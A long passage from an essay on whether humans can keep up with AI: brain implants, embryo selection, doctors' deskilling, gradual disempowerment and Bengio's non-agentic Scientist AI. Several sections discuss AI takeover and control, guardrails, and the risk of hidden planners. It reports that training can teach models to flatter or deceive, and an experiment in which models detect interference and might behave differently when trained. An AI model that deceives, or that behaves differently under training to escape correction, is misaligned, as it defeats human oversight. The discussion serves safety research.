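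Neuralink gets most of the attention, but Neurotech Reports' *BCI Competitors Race to Rack Up Human Participants* (2025) described it as far behind companies that entered the field earlier. Academic teams have been implanting electrodes in paralysed people for over twenty years. Scientific American's *Brain implant allows people who are paralyzed to type using their thoughts* reports that a participant working with one such team recently typed 22 words a minute, with 1.6 per cent of words wrong, by attempting to press the keys of an imaginary keyboard. Synchron, which had fitted ten people by 2025, avoids opening the skull by putting its electrodes inside a blood vessel, but there they pick up signals from far fewer cells. In March 2026 the Chinese company Neuracle reportedly won approval to sell its implant, which would put China ahead of the United States in bringing one to market.

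In *Think Fast*, Paradromics claims a rate of over 200 bits per second, more than 20 times Neuralink's first results. But the company designed the benchmark itself, and it measures how much information the device can carry, not how fast a person can decide what to say.

Scores from different tests are hard to compare. In *Comparison of Point-and-Click Performance Between the Brainfingers BCI and the Mouse*, a 2026 study of a headband that needs no surgery, people using an ordinary mouse scored 4.8 to 6.4 bits per second, well below Neuralink's figure for a mouse. People using the headband scored only 0.3 to 0.5, so surgically implanted devices do seem to be faster.

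### Ten bits per second

Musk assumes that people think much faster than they can type or talk. Two neuroscientists at the California Institute of Technology, Zheng and Meister (2024), dispute this in *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*. They estimate that almost every kind of human behaviour runs at about 10 bits per second.

Their simplest example is a skilled typist, who copies 120 words a minute, or about ten characters a second. Each character of English carries only about one bit of information, because a reader can often guess the next letter, so the typist produces about 10 bits per second. By the same calculation, the Neuralink users who type 40 words a minute produce about 3.3 bits per second.

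A typist's fingers might limit their speed, so Zheng and Meister look for tasks in which people take in information without having to act on it at once. In blindfolded speedcubing, competitors study a scrambled Rubik's cube and then solve it without seeing it. The cube has about 2⁶⁵ possible arrangements, and one record holder studied it for roughly 5.5 seconds, which works out at 11.8 bits per second. A memory champion who learned the order of a pack of cards in 12.74 seconds took in about 18 bits per second. Players of the video game StarCraft manage 10. The highest figures on their list, for recognising objects, reading and speaking, are between about 30 and 50. The senses collect around a billion bits per second, and nobody knows why the brain needs so many cells to reduce them to so few.

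Speedcubers are the best evidence against Musk. If the hands were the bottleneck, studying the cube should be much quicker than solving it, but competitors spend about equal time on each. Zheng and Meister predict that Musk's brain would communicate with a computer at about 10 bits per second however many electrodes he had, and that he could just as well use a telephone. They call the feeling of having a faster inner life the "Musk illusion". They suggest it arises because a person could do any of a thousand things in the next second and so feels able to do them all.

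They also doubt that most patients need high-capacity implants. Most paralysed people can speak, so they could dictate text or give a robot short commands. Companies have tried to restore sight with electrodes in the eye, but all their patients remained legally blind, and a computer that describes the scene aloud would have helped them more. The main companies went out of business while their hardware was still in people's heads.

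The neuroscientist Britton Sauerbrei called the findings on conscious tasks "airtight" but noted that unconscious processes such as walking could run at much higher rates, according to Case Western Reserve University's *Med's Britton Sauerbrei examines a new study* (2025). In *The Speed of Human Thought, and Its Implications for Brain-Computer Interfaces*, Matt Angle, who heads Paradromics, calculates that if 14 groups of joints can each take ten positions and change them ten times a second, describing a person's posture takes 14 × log₂10 × 10, or about 465 bits per second.

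The calculation treats every combination of joints as equally likely and as a separate choice, which is like measuring the information in typing by counting the keys and ignoring how predictable English is. It doesn't show that anyone decides faster than 10 bits per second, and Angle doesn't really claim that it does. He concedes that if that estimate is right, it undermines the hope of using implants to transcend human limits, and he jokes that the part most in need of replacement may be our thinking. He defends his products by saying that people want to see their children's faces and move their own arms, not hear a description or give orders to a robot. He adds that a device may have to record a lot of data to extract a little, as a speed camera needs a sharp picture to read a few characters on a number plate. These are good reasons to build better implants for patients, but they don't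 support getting one to keep up with machines.

Jiang (2026), in *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?*, is slightly more open to the possibility that implants could help. All the measurements come from people using their natural bodies, so the brain could be forming plans faster than they show. But an implant that read those plans would also pick up words the person was reading silently, or had considered and rejected. Someone would have to confirm which words counted as speech, and that takes attention, which is slow. Jiang expects real gains at first, from fewer errors and less effort, but strongly diminishing gains later. Uploading skills looks even less promising, because one pianist's brain activity would be of little use to another with different hands, muscles and habits of correcting mistakes.

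Communicating with machines faster may also matter less than checking what they do with their orders, which is the harder job. At one bit per character, a 20-word order contains about 100 bits, which a person can type in ten seconds, and generals have directed armies with shorter orders. If a program writes 100 words a second and a person reads four, it takes 25 people to read the output of one program, even if they understand everything the first time. An implant would help only if it sped up comprehension, and none of the devices in trials is designed to do that.

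### Choosing among embryos

Genetic selection targets intelligence itself. In fertility treatment, doctors often create several embryos and then choose which to implant. A laboratory can read an embryo's DNA from a few cells and combine the small effects of many thousands of genetic variants into a score that predicts a trait. Shulman and Bostrom (2014), in *Embryo selection for cognitive enhancement*, worked out what would happen if parents always chose the embryo with the highest score for intelligence.

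IQ scores have a standard deviation of 15 points across the population, but embryos from the same couple vary less because siblings share many of their genes. If genes account for half of the variance in IQ, and half of that genetic variance lies between siblings, the standard deviation among embryos is 15 × √(0.5 × 0.5), or 7.5 points, the figure Shulman and Bostrom use. The highest of ten random draws from a bell curve is, on average, 1.54 standard deviations above the mean. Selecting the best of ten embryos with a perfect predictor would therefore add an average of 1.54 × 7.5, or about 11.5 points, compared with choosing at random.

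Real predictors are far from perfect, and the gain from embryo selection is proportional to the correlation between predicted and actual values. That correlation is the square root of the share of variance that the predictor explains. A predictor that explains a tenth of the variance among embryos therefore gives √0.1, or about 32 per cent, of the gain that a perfect predictor would give.

| Embryos to choose from | Best embryo, in standard deviations above the mean | IQ gain, perfect predictor | IQ gain, predictor capturing a tenth |
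|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 4.2 | 1.3 |
| 5 | 1.16 | 8.7 | 2.8 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 11.5 | 3.6 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 18.8 | 5.9 |

Having ten times as many embryos to choose from gives far less than ten times the gain. Many couples also don't get ten usable embryos from a round of treatment, and the one they choose may not lead to a birth.

In 2016 and 2017 the online analysis *Embryo selection* estimated that choosing the best of ten embryos with the best predictor then available would gain about 3 IQ points, and that methods using common genetic variants could gain at most 9. Companies now claim gains well above 3 points. In 2024 the Guardian reported that an American start-up, Heliospect, was offering couples a gain of more than six points. Herasight said in 2025 that its predictor explained about 16 per cent of the variance in general cognitive ability. If half of that variance is between siblings,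 the standard deviation of predicted IQ among embryos is 15 × √0.08, or 4.2 points, and choosing the best of ten gains about 6.5 points.

The main scientific dispute is over whether such predictors work as well between siblings as between strangers. Parents who carry variants linked to success at school also tend to give their children more books and better schools, so a score can partly measure the home. Two embryos of the same couple would share a home, so the difference between their scores can't reflect it. In *Nature Genetics* in 2022, Aysu Okbay and colleagues analysed data on three million people and found that direct genetic effects accounted for only about half the strength of the link between a child's score for education and how far the child went in school. If the same held for Herasight's predictor, the gain from choosing among ten embryos would fall from 6.5 points to a little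 over 3.

In 2019 Ehud Karavani and colleagues estimated that selecting embryos for intelligence would add about 2.5 IQ points. They also tested genetic scores for height, which are more accurate than those for intelligence, in 28 large families with grown children. The child with the highest score was the tallest in only a quarter of the families. Scores are also less accurate for people without European ancestry, because most of the data come from Europeans. In 2024 the American College of Medical Genetics and Genomics advised doctors not to offer this type of embryo screening as a clinical service yet.

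A few points would still matter at the top of the scale. About one person in 740 has an IQ above 145. If selection raised the average of a group of children by 6 points, about one in 215 would score that high, more than three times the usual share. Somebody who hopes that brilliant people will solve the problem of controlling machines could reasonably care more about this increase than about the average.

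Shulman and Bostrom expected embryo selection to have significant but probably not drastic effects over 50 years. They saw more potential in eggs and sperm made from stem cells. With these, a laboratory could produce hundreds of embryos to choose from. It could also turn cells from the best embryos into new eggs and sperm, and repeat the selection for several generations without waiting for anyone to grow up. Scientists have bred mice from eggs made this way, but no human baby has yet been born from one.

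### Twenty years against a few months

However well embryo selection works, it would take decades to help people keep up with machines, because the children have to grow up first. A child from an embryo chosen in 2027 would turn twenty in about 2048 and could become a trained researcher some years after that.

In *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026), METR found that its time horizon, the length of task that an AI model completes half the time, had doubled about every 196 days since 2019 and every 89 days since 2024. At the faster rate, the horizon would grow about eightfold during a single pregnancy, and at the slower rate about two and a half times.

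Over twenty years, even the slower rate would give 37 doublings, an increase of more than a hundred billion times. The size of that figure is a reason not to extrapolate so far. The trend covers only seven years, METR considers its measurements unreliable above 16 hours, and nobody knows how to convert hours of work into IQ points. But under almost any assumption, AI would improve faster than embryo selection could raise human intelligence. Even if the horizon doubled only every two years, it would grow a thousandfold before the first selected children came of age, while people would get one increase of a few IQ points. Hawking saw this problem in 2001, using a much cruder measure.

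He preferred implants because they don't require waiting for a child to grow up, but testing them is slow. Neuralink needed almost three years to go from its first patient to permission for a pivotal trial, and that trial is for people with a fatal disease, for whom a doctor can justify considerable risk. Operating on healthy brains would require far more evidence of safety and a benefit that a keyboard doesn't provide.

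### Objections to enhancement

An implant might give a hostile machine a way in. In a 2008 laboratory experiment, Daniel Halperin and colleagues used radio to take control of an implantable heart defibrillator, switch off its treatment and trigger a shock. A similar attack on a brain implant could send false commands to whatever the patient was controlling. Defenders of implants can answer that encryption has improved and that Neuralink's current product only reads signals, so a hacker could not use it to put ideas into anybody's head. But the symbiosis Musk has in mind requires an implant that also sends signals to the brain. Giving everyone an implant would also be a strange way to prepare for an enemy that excels at breaking into computers, because each implant is a computer it could attack.

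Research meant to help people compete with machines also improves the machines. In *Response to Stephen Hawking*, the inventor Ray Kurzweil (2001) agreed that machine intelligence was accelerating and attributed this partly to our growing ability to work out how the brain does things and copy it. He regards this as progress, but it should discourage anyone who hoped to use brain research to stay ahead. The software that reads brain signals is also AI. As it gets better at predicting what a patient wants to say, it composes more of the message, and the patient's role shifts towards approving it. In experiments with human-AI teams, people who worked with a machine better than themselves usually made its results worse, and connecting the machine to the brain instead of the fingers does not obviously change that.

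Some defenders would answer that the machine in such a pair is no rival because it belongs to the person. The writer in *Erewhon* who called tools extra limbs saw them the same way. V. I. Medvedev and A. A. Aldasheva made the same objection to Warwick's book in 2000, describing machines as "man-made human organs". They added that if some machines rebelled, people could use others to fight them. Warwick's robotic hand fits their description of an organ, since it moved only when he did. But a component that did most of the thinking would be its owner's organ only while it shared the owner's goals. Anyone who relied on it would first have to ensure that it did, which is the problem implants are supposed to help with.

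Enhancement could also set people against each other. Warwick told Scientific American that he expects people who refuse implants to become "some sort of subspecies", and he compares their future position to that of cows today. That is as much a threat as a forecast, and it resembles the world of de Garis's Terrans and Cyborgs. Goldstein's commitment problem could then arise between groups of people, and those left behind might be tempted to attack before the others grew too strong.

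Defenders of enhancement usually reply that new technologies start out expensive and then spread. The cost of embryo selection partly supports them. *Embryo selection* estimated that choosing for intelligence added only about 2,000 dollars for a couple already having fertility treatment, and a health service could pay that for everyone. The gains are also too small to create a separate caste in one generation. Neither reply works for the strong versions of enhancement, which are repeated selection in the laboratory or an implant that made people think faster. These would be the most useful against machines, but also the most divisive.

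### Stopping the machines to let people catch up

Some supporters of enhancement accept that people will not keep up with machines unless the machines' development stops. Yudkowsky and Soares, who expect a superintelligence to kill everyone, want an international halt to its development and see making people more intelligent as one way to use the time. They think that controlling a superintelligence is too hard for today's researchers and that a failed attempt would leave no chance to try again. Much more capable people might solve the problem, or at least recognise more reliably that they hadn't. Such people could take decades to appear, but under a halt, enhancement would only have to finish before development resumed.

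METR's doubling times don't undermine this version. It would also need only a few thousand exceptional researchers, so most people could remain unenhanced. And it gives a halt a purpose and an end, which critics of a pause often ask for.

But the plan depends on a halt that lasts more than twenty years. Butler's competing manufacturers would have a reason to break it throughout, and breaking it would get easier as computers became cheaper. Governments that could enforce the halt would already have removed much of the danger, while those that couldn't would get a new generation of very clever people, some of whom would be very good at building AI. A high IQ also doesn't make anyone careful or honest. The case for the plan is strongest if the obstacle to safe machines is a shortage of ability. If the obstacle is that companies and states are in a hurry, more intelligent people would be in a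 hurry too unless something else had changed.

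## Loss of skill among doctors who worked with AI

People can fall behind machines by losing abilities as well as by failing to gain them. Deskilling is the loss of a human ability after a machine takes over the task. Butler's professor thought people would gradually come to depend on machines without noticing, but he had no measurements. The best-known measurements of deskilling now come from colonoscopy, in which a doctor guides a camera through a patient's large intestine to look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI software can analyze the video during the procedure and mark suspicious spots on the screen.

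### Four clinics in Poland

Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres that introduced such software in late 2021. The software came on automatically on some days and was off on others, so the same doctors worked both with and without it. Each of the 19 doctors had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies, and they averaged 27.6 years of experience. The researchers compared the doctors' adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations in which a doctor finds at least one adenoma, in the three months before the software was introduced and the three months after.

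| Period | Software | Examinations | Adenoma detection rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before introduction | None | 795 | 28.4% |
| After introduction | Off | 648 | 22.4% |
| After introduction | On | 734 | 25.3% |

The doctors' detection rate without AI fell by 6 percentage points (95 per cent confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). Most press reports left out that the doctors also found adenomas less often with the software on than they had before they got it (last row of the table), although chance could explain that difference. In a randomised trial, the same device had raised detection by about a fifth. If the Polish doctors had searched as well as before, in similar patients, the software should have brought their rate to about 34 per cent. Either they searched less carefully even when it was on, or something else had changed in the clinics.

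### What else changed that winter

All four centres got the software within three weeks of each other, and the study has no comparison group of doctors who never used it. Some other change that winter could therefore have lowered the detection rate. On 1 January 2022 Poland suspended its national screening programme, and the centres used the freed capacity to take more patients from their waiting lists. Diagnostic examinations rose from 795 in the first period to 1,382 in the second.

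Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI at Queen Mary University of London, suggested that the doctors might have been more tired or rushed, according to Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025). However, the workload figures leave out the screening examinations that had stopped, so the doctors' total workload may have risen much less. A change in the patients is a more serious possibility. Those in the second period were slightly younger, which tends to lower the detection rate, but more of them were men, which tends to raise it. Adjusting for age and sex made almost no difference to the result. But the researchers could adjust only for what the clinics had recorded, and the clinics had not recorded why more than a third of the patients needed the examination.

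The drop was also uneven. The detection rate fell from 37.5 to 22.4 per cent among the five women and from 25.2 to 22.4 per cent among the 14 men, and the men's drop could easily be chance. Deskilling would not explain this difference, so a few doctors may have produced most of the effect. The two centres with the highest rates at the start also had the largest drops, as expected if their early results were partly luck.

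Osmani doubted that doctors with decades of experience could lose a skill in three months, and thought they might simply have changed their habits. There is some evidence for this from a laboratory experiment, in which doctors moved their eyes over less of the screen when AI was marking polyps for them. Van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025), in a letter with the same title as the study, call such a change "skill reallocation". They write that when a tool reliably does part of a job, people practise that part less and attend to other things. They consider this harmless as long as hospitals preserve the abilities they would need if the tool failed. Whether doctors have changed a habit or lost a skill matters after a failure, because they can change a habit back much faster than they can relearn a skill.

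### Later studies

*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) covers 5,013 colonoscopies by 13 Norwegian doctors, who worked first without AI, then with it, then without it again. The study measured the share of colonoscopies in which a doctor found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres. For the six experienced doctors, the share was 28.3 per cent before AI, 26.7 per cent with it and 27.2 per cent afterwards. For the seven less experienced doctors, it rose from 31.9 to 39.5 per cent with AI, then fell to 36.3 per cent without it. After adjustment for differences between patients, neither group did significantly better or worse at the end than at the start.

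The experienced doctors' odds of finding a polyp after the AI was removed were 0.93 times their odds before it was introduced, with a confidence interval of 0.76 to 1.12. This is compatible with a modest lasting loss, but hardly with one as large as the Polish estimate of 0.69. Both results could be right, though. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, and Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the effect may fade once doctors stop using AI. The experienced Norwegians also got no benefit from the software, so perhaps they never came to rely on it.

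A Japanese hospital gives more direct evidence against the Polish finding, because its doctors kept using AI in some rooms and not in others. Okumura, Kudo and colleagues (2025), in *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection*, analysed 4,712 examinations there over three years and found no decline in those done without AI. However, the doctors might have improved with three years of practice, which could have hidden a small loss. A letter about the data, *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy* (2026), points out that doctors working without AI found invasive cancer more than twice as often as those working with it. It suggests that the software draws attention to trivial growths and away from dangerous ones. Differences between the patients could also explain the gap, since a large tumour is hard to miss with or without AI.

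The evidence that experienced doctors suffer a lasting loss of skill is therefore weak. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, found direct evidence of deskilling only in the Polish study, which Budzyń and his co-authors themselves call "hypothesis-generating". It remains plausible that doctors search less well while they are used to having AI's help.

None of these studies followed doctors who had learned colonoscopy with AI from the beginning. An editorial reported in the limbic's *AI lifts adenoma detection across all skill levels* warned that trainees could come to depend on the software, and that it could hide their lack of skill until somebody took it away. *Is AI ruining our skills?* (Lenharo, 2026) describes a trial that suggests a similar problem among software engineers. Researchers at Anthropic gave 52 engineers a coding task and prompted half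 of them to use an AI assistant. In a quiz afterwards, those with the assistant averaged 50 per cent and the others 67 per cent. The group with the assistant had the most trouble finding errors in code, which is the skill a person most needs when supervising a machine.

### Pilots, accountants and sextants

Airlines have relied on autopilots for much longer than doctors have used AI. In 2016 Andreas Haslbeck and Hans-Jürgen Hörmann reported on 126 airline pilots who flew an approach by hand in a simulator. Long-haul pilots, who make few landings, flew less precisely than short-haul pilots, and recent practice mattered more than how long ago they had trained. In 2014 Stephen Casner and colleagues tested 16 pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator. Most could still control the aircraft by hand, even if they seldom did. They had more trouble with mental tasks that the automation usually handled, such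 as keeping track of their position without a map display.

A whole office can lose skills in the same way, even without AI. According to Lenharo, Tapani Rinta-Kahila and his team studied accountants who had used an automated system for more than a decade. When their employer took it away, the accountants had forgotten how to do several routine tasks.

Some organisations deliberately maintain an old skill. By 2006 the US Navy had stopped teaching its officers to find a ship's position from the stars, because a satellite receiver is accurate to within metres, whereas even a skilled navigator using the stars can fix a position only to within a mile or two. The Naval Academy resumed the lessons in 2015, since an enemy can jam satellite signals or break into a ship's computers. The new lessons took only about three hours, which is enough to understand the method but not to become good at it.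 A navy that wants a usable backup must also pay for sextants and regular practice at sea.

The navy can practise with a sextant safely because its satellite receivers are still running, but doctors who practise without AI may put patients at risk. Van de Sande and colleagues want hospitals to schedule periods of work or simulation with the AI off. Twenty randomised trials found that AI raised the adenoma detection rate by an average of 8.1 percentage points. If a clinic switched it off for one examination in ten, about eight more patients in every 1,000 would have undetected adenomas. The gap in the Polish clinics was only 2.9 points, which would mean about three more patients. Budzyń and colleagues suspect that trials exaggerate the benefit of AI, because the doctors in the comparison groups may themselves have lost some skill. Practising on simulators would avoid the risk to patients but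 take up doctors' time.

Such practice is easy to cut because the clinic pays for it every week but benefits only if the software fails. In the meantime, a rival that skips it will look better. Butler described similar competition between manufacturers, but over machines rather than skills.

### Losing influence without a war

A clinic that loses its software can send patients elsewhere. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) consider a wider case, in which AI replaces people in almost every role. They argue that humanity could then permanently lose control of its future without any machine seeking power or any sudden leap in AI's abilities.

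According to Kulveit and colleagues, economies and governments serve people partly because people influence them deliberately, by voting, striking or choosing what to buy. These institutions also need people to do the work, and the researchers think this need matters more than it seems, because nobody has seen a society without it. In the United States, about 60 per cent of GDP goes to labour, and consumer spending makes up about 70 per cent. Firms produce what people want largely because people have wages to spend. If AI did the work, people would lose those wages and much of their influence over what firms produce.

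A government funded mainly by taxes on AI profits would have less reason to keep its citizens healthy, educated and willing to work, or to let them vote, than one that depends on their taxes. Oil wealth provides a partial test. The political scientist Michael Ross found in 2001 that it tends to make states less democratic, but Norway, which was a democracy long before it found oil, has remained one. Strong institutions can apparently outlast the need that helped create them, at least for some decades and while the state still needs people to staff it.

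Culture is the third system in the argument. People could come to get most of their entertainment, news and even companionship from AI, which would give whoever or whatever steered it great influence over their opinions. Changes in one system would also weaken resistance in the others. For example, companies that profited from replacing workers could block laws meant to protect human jobs by spending those profits on lobbying and swaying public opinion.

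Deskilling would speed up the shift to AI before the machines were ready. Few people will train for years to do a job they expect AI to take over, and few firms will pay for the training. The resulting shortage of skilled people would give firms another reason to use AI. People might remain comfortable, living on dividends or state payments while their share of economic power shrank. In a worse case, AI systems would outbid them for land and energy until they could no longer afford necessities.

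Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that Kulveit and his co-authors describe only the feedback that makes matters worse and ignore people's reactions, which would slow it down. He argues that societies interpret what is happening to them, and that people who expect to lose their livelihoods form movements, demand laws and refuse to cooperate. He borrows the historian Alex Roland's comparison of a technology to an open door, which people still have to decide to walk through.

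Kulveit and colleagues anticipated part of this objection, replying that people might well notice but fail to coordinate, because anyone who held back would lose ground to competitors. That is a good reason to expect resistance to be difficult, but it doesn't show that resistance would fail. Its chances depend heavily on timing. A strike hurts an employer who needs the strikers, so workers have the most power early on, when the danger is still easy to dismiss.

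Jedlička expects serious social conflict, possibly before advanced AI arrives, because people will act on what they think is coming. De Garis's war between Terrans and Cosmists is an extreme version of the same idea. If Jedlička is right, humanity is more likely to fight over whether to give up power than to lose it gradually without a struggle.

### The threat to switch machines off

Dependence also weakens people in a conflict with the machines. A threat works only if the other side believes that the threatener would be better off carrying it out than giving in. Suppose a society produces 100 units a year with its machines and has kept enough skills and older equipment to produce 80 without them. If the machines start taking part of the output for their own purposes, this society gains by switching them off once they take more than 20 units. A society that could produce only 10 units without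 them would do better to accept the loss until the machines took more than 90, and a machine that could plan could make the same calculation.

In Goldstein's terms, this dependence widens the bargaining range, because people would accept much worse deals before they chose to fight. This could make war less likely, but the additional deals are all bad for people. The peace would resemble the life of well-kept horses, which Butler's professor refused to live.

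People would still have some bargaining power, because as long as machines need human miners, engineers and chip makers, they also have a lot to lose from a breakdown. People could believably threaten to shut down one data centre, but not the whole internet, because that would also cut off payments and emergency services. Such small threats require systems that people can switch off separately, and substitutes for whatever each one does, which could be trained people, simpler machines or other AI that does not act by itself.

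The Polish clinics could still give up the software with a tolerable drop in detection, since their doctors found adenomas without it about four-fifths as often as they had before the clinics adopted it. But those doctors trained without AI, and many of them will retire within the next decade or two. After that, how far detection drops when the software is off will depend on whether their successors ever learned to work without it.

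## Scientist AI, a machine that answers but does not act

People would lose less by switching off an autonomous machine if they had AI that did the same thinking but left the acting to them. Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist at the Université de Montréal who won the Turing Award for helping to develop modern AI, is trying to build such a system. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) call it Scientist AI in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*. It would be non-agentic, meaning that it would answer questions or make predictions without pursuing goals in the world. Scientists could use it for research, including on how to build more intelligent AI safely, and developers could use it to check what AI agents were about to do.

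Bengio and his co-authors doubt that people could rely on a deal with powerful machines. They think an agreement that suited both sides would probably last only until the machine could take over, which in Goldstein's model is when it is almost certain to win and has little to lose by fighting. They would rather not create such an opponent.

### Averaging over theories

Scientist AI has two parts. A world model generates causal theories that explain the available data. An inference machine averages over these theories to estimate the probability that a proposed answer to a question is right. A theory counts for more the simpler it is and the more likely it makes the observed data.

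Suppose two patients have taken a new drug and stayed healthy, and a doctor asks how likely it is to damage the liver of a third. One theory is that the drug is harmless, and the other is that half of all people carry a gene variant that makes the drug damage their livers. Each extra bit needed to write a theory down halves its starting weight, so if the gene theory takes two more bits than the harmless-drug theory, it starts with a quarter of the weight.

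| | Drug is harmless | Drug harms half of patients |
|---|---|---|
| Starting weight | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Chance that two patients stay healthy | 1 | 0.25 |
| Product of the two | 0.8 | 0.05 |
| New weight (product divided by 0.85) | 0.94 | 0.06 |
| Risk to the third patient | 0 | 0.5 |

The weighted average is 0.94 × 0 + 0.06 × 0.5, or a risk of about 3 per cent. A system that relied only on the leading theory would put the risk at zero. If a hospital blocked any treatment with a predicted risk above 1 per cent, it would block the third dose if it used the average but allow it if it used only the leading theory. Two more healthy patients would bring the average down to about 0.8 per cent.

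Bengio and colleagues consider this caution an important safety advantage. Several explanations often fit the same data equally well, and ordinary training lets a neural network settle on one and become overconfident. The system could average over possible readings of an instruction in the same way. If an action would be dangerous under one plausible reading, the system would report a substantial risk even if another reading made the action harmless.

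No computer can list every possible theory, so a neural network would have to learn to approximate the average. It could practise on examples that the world model generated, much as Go programs learn by playing against themselves. But the rules of Go are short and already known, whereas a world model would have to discover the rules. By early 2025 researchers had tried the proposed methods only on narrow subjects with short theories.

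The system can also miss a theory. Bengio and colleagues compare the search for theories to looking for every mountain in the world with only an altimeter. They would start by giving the system all the theories that human scientists have proposed. In the drug example, a system that had never considered the gene variant would confidently put the risk at zero, so the averaging protects people only against dangers that appear in at least one theory the system considers.

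### Why goals should not arise

Bengio and his co-authors argue that an agent needs intelligence, goals, and affordances (the range of things it can do) to be dangerous. A fully paralysed person may be very intelligent but has no affordances. Scientist AI would be highly intelligent, but it would output only probabilities, and its training would give it no goals. They think removing any one of the three would prevent most ways of losing control, but they restrict both goals and affordances in case one restriction fails.

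"Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks" argues that current AI systems pick up goals partly by imitating people. A language model learns to continue text written by people, who want to survive, win arguments and avoid trouble. Developers then reward the model for answers people like, which can teach it to flatter or deceive.

To avoid imitating people, Scientist AI would learn from records of who claimed what. If someone wrote that AI will never surpass humans, the training data would record that this person wrote it, and the system would treat whether the claim is true as a separate question. It would then try to explain why the person wrote it. The claim might be true, or the person might have been mistaken or lying. Because the system would learn to explain lies rather than imitate them, it could learn a lot about liars without learning to lie itself.

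The training would also ignore what happened after people used the answers, a property that Bengio's group calls consequence invariance. A system rewarded for correctly predicting next year's traffic could score better by causing predictable traffic jams. Scientist AI would learn only from a fixed set of past data, which its answers could not change. Each question has one correct probability given the data, so a perfectly trained system could not choose an answer for its effect. It would keep no memory from one question to the next, which would make it hard to carry out a plan over many answers.

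Scientist AI is a good reply to the argument from instrumental convergence, because a system without a goal has no use for power. But real training only approximates the correct probabilities, and a system that predicts people well must represent their plans. Critics therefore worry that the network might develop an internal planner, which could distort some of its answers.

### How rare would dangerous predictors be?

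Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, try to limit that risk mathematically. They imagine all the predictors that training could produce and group them by how far they are from the correct probabilities. A predictor counts as dangerous if it would make serious harm too likely even behind a guardrail, a safety check that withholds any answer with too high a predicted risk. If *R* is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any group, and training makes them at most *C* times as common within a group, then

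probability of a dangerous predictor ≤ *C* × *R*.

For example, if one predictor in a billion is dangerous and training makes such predictors up to a thousand times as common, the chance of getting one is at most one in a million.

Bengio and colleagues expect *R* to be tiny because a large, difficult crime would require the predictor to understate the danger many times in a coordinated way. Ten independent errors, each with a one-in-ten chance, would all occur together once in ten billion times. They expect *C* to be small because nothing in training rewards harmful results.

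The inequality is sound, but nobody has measured either number for a real system. Errors with a common cause, such as a hidden planner, would not be independent. Training might also produce networks with such planners more easily than equally accurate networks without them, which would raise *C* by accident. The 2026 paper allows for such accidents and argues that they should be limited, but does not prove this. It also relies on the system explaining its reasoning in sentences that people can inspect, and admits that a network could hold beliefs it cannot put into words.

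The result covers only dangers that come from the predictor itself. It excludes misuse, mistakes caused by too little data or computing power, and agents that somebody builds on top of the predictor. The paper also lists requirements for turning ordinary text into records of who claimed what, but gives no finished method.

### What LawZero has produced

Bengio launched LawZero, a non-profit in Montreal, in June 2025 to develop Scientist AI. Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?* reports that it started with 40 million dollars from philanthropists, while TRT World's *Scientist launches AI to detect rogue systems attempting to deceive humans* puts the figure at 30 million. In September 2026, Canada and Germany promised up to 300 million Canadian dollars more (LawZero, 2026). TVN24's *Wspólny projekt Kanady i Niemiec. Pomaga jeden z ojców chrzestnych AI* reports that Canada will contribute 150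 million Canadian dollars and Germany 100 million euros. The money will pay for more researchers, a Berlin office and computing facilities in Canada.

So far LawZero has published mostly theory. In late November 2026 its research page listed the 2025 proposal, a non-technical overview and experiments on existing language models, but no finished Scientist AI. When the chip maker Nvidia donated computing resources in July, LawZero called them essential for training and evaluating the core components at scale. This suggests that most of that work was still to come.

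Damiano Fornasiere and colleagues tested whether language models can notice interference with their own processing. They disturbed a model's internal signals while it processed one sentence, by blanking some of them or adding random noise, and then asked the model which sentence they had disturbed. According to LawZero, models from three families could all locate the disturbance easily, often without error. One model, Qwen3-32B, could to some extent tell blanking from noise without any examples. Developers sometimes blank signals during training, so a model might be able to detect that it was being trained and behave differently. This strengthens the case for an alternative to current AI, but it doesn't show that Scientist AI would work.

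LawZero plans to start by adapting an existing model as a guardrail. TRT World reports that Bengio told the Guardian the aim was to demonstrate the method, then persuade donors, governments or AI companies to pay for a version as large as the leading models. The adapted version would test the idea only partly, because it would start from a model that had already learned to imitate people. According to the 2025 paper, only training a new system from scratch would remove the risk that comes with this imitation.

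In January 2026 Bengio said he was increasingly confident of finding a solution to the technical problem in a reasonable time, according to Infobae's *Uno de los ‘padrinos de la IA’ afirma haber hallado una solución* (2026). But he does not want companies to carry on as usual until then. In a November interview with CBS News, he urged them to stop developing ever more capable systems.

### Other proposals to limit autonomy

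In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), the engineer Eric Drexler proposed a different way to avoid a single powerful agent. He expects advanced AI to consist of many separate services, each with limited resources and a limited task, such as translating a text or designing a circuit. Even the work of improving AI could be divided among them. Unlike Scientist AI, a service could take actions, but it would stop when its task was done. People would decide how to combine the services.

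Combining services is also the weak point, since somebody could connect a planning service to others that send emails, write code and buy equipment. According to a passage quoted in *Unfortunately, I think that tool AIs want to become agents*, Drexler assumes, rather than disputes, that concerns about agents are important.

The physicist Anthony Aguirre relies more on law. He heads the Future of Life Institute, one of LawZero's backers, and argues in *Keep the Future Human* (2025) that the greatest danger comes from combining high autonomy, generality and intelligence in one system. A self-driving car is autonomous but can only drive, so it poses no comparable threat. Aguirre wants governments to cap the computing power used for AI, at 10²⁷ operations to train a system and 10²⁰ operations a second to run it. If each copy of a human-level AI needs 10¹⁴ operations a second, as in the earlier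 example based on Karnofsky's argument, the running limit would still allow a million copies. The training limit would therefore have to prevent anyone from creating such an AI, which becomes harder as programmers learn to do more with the same computing power.

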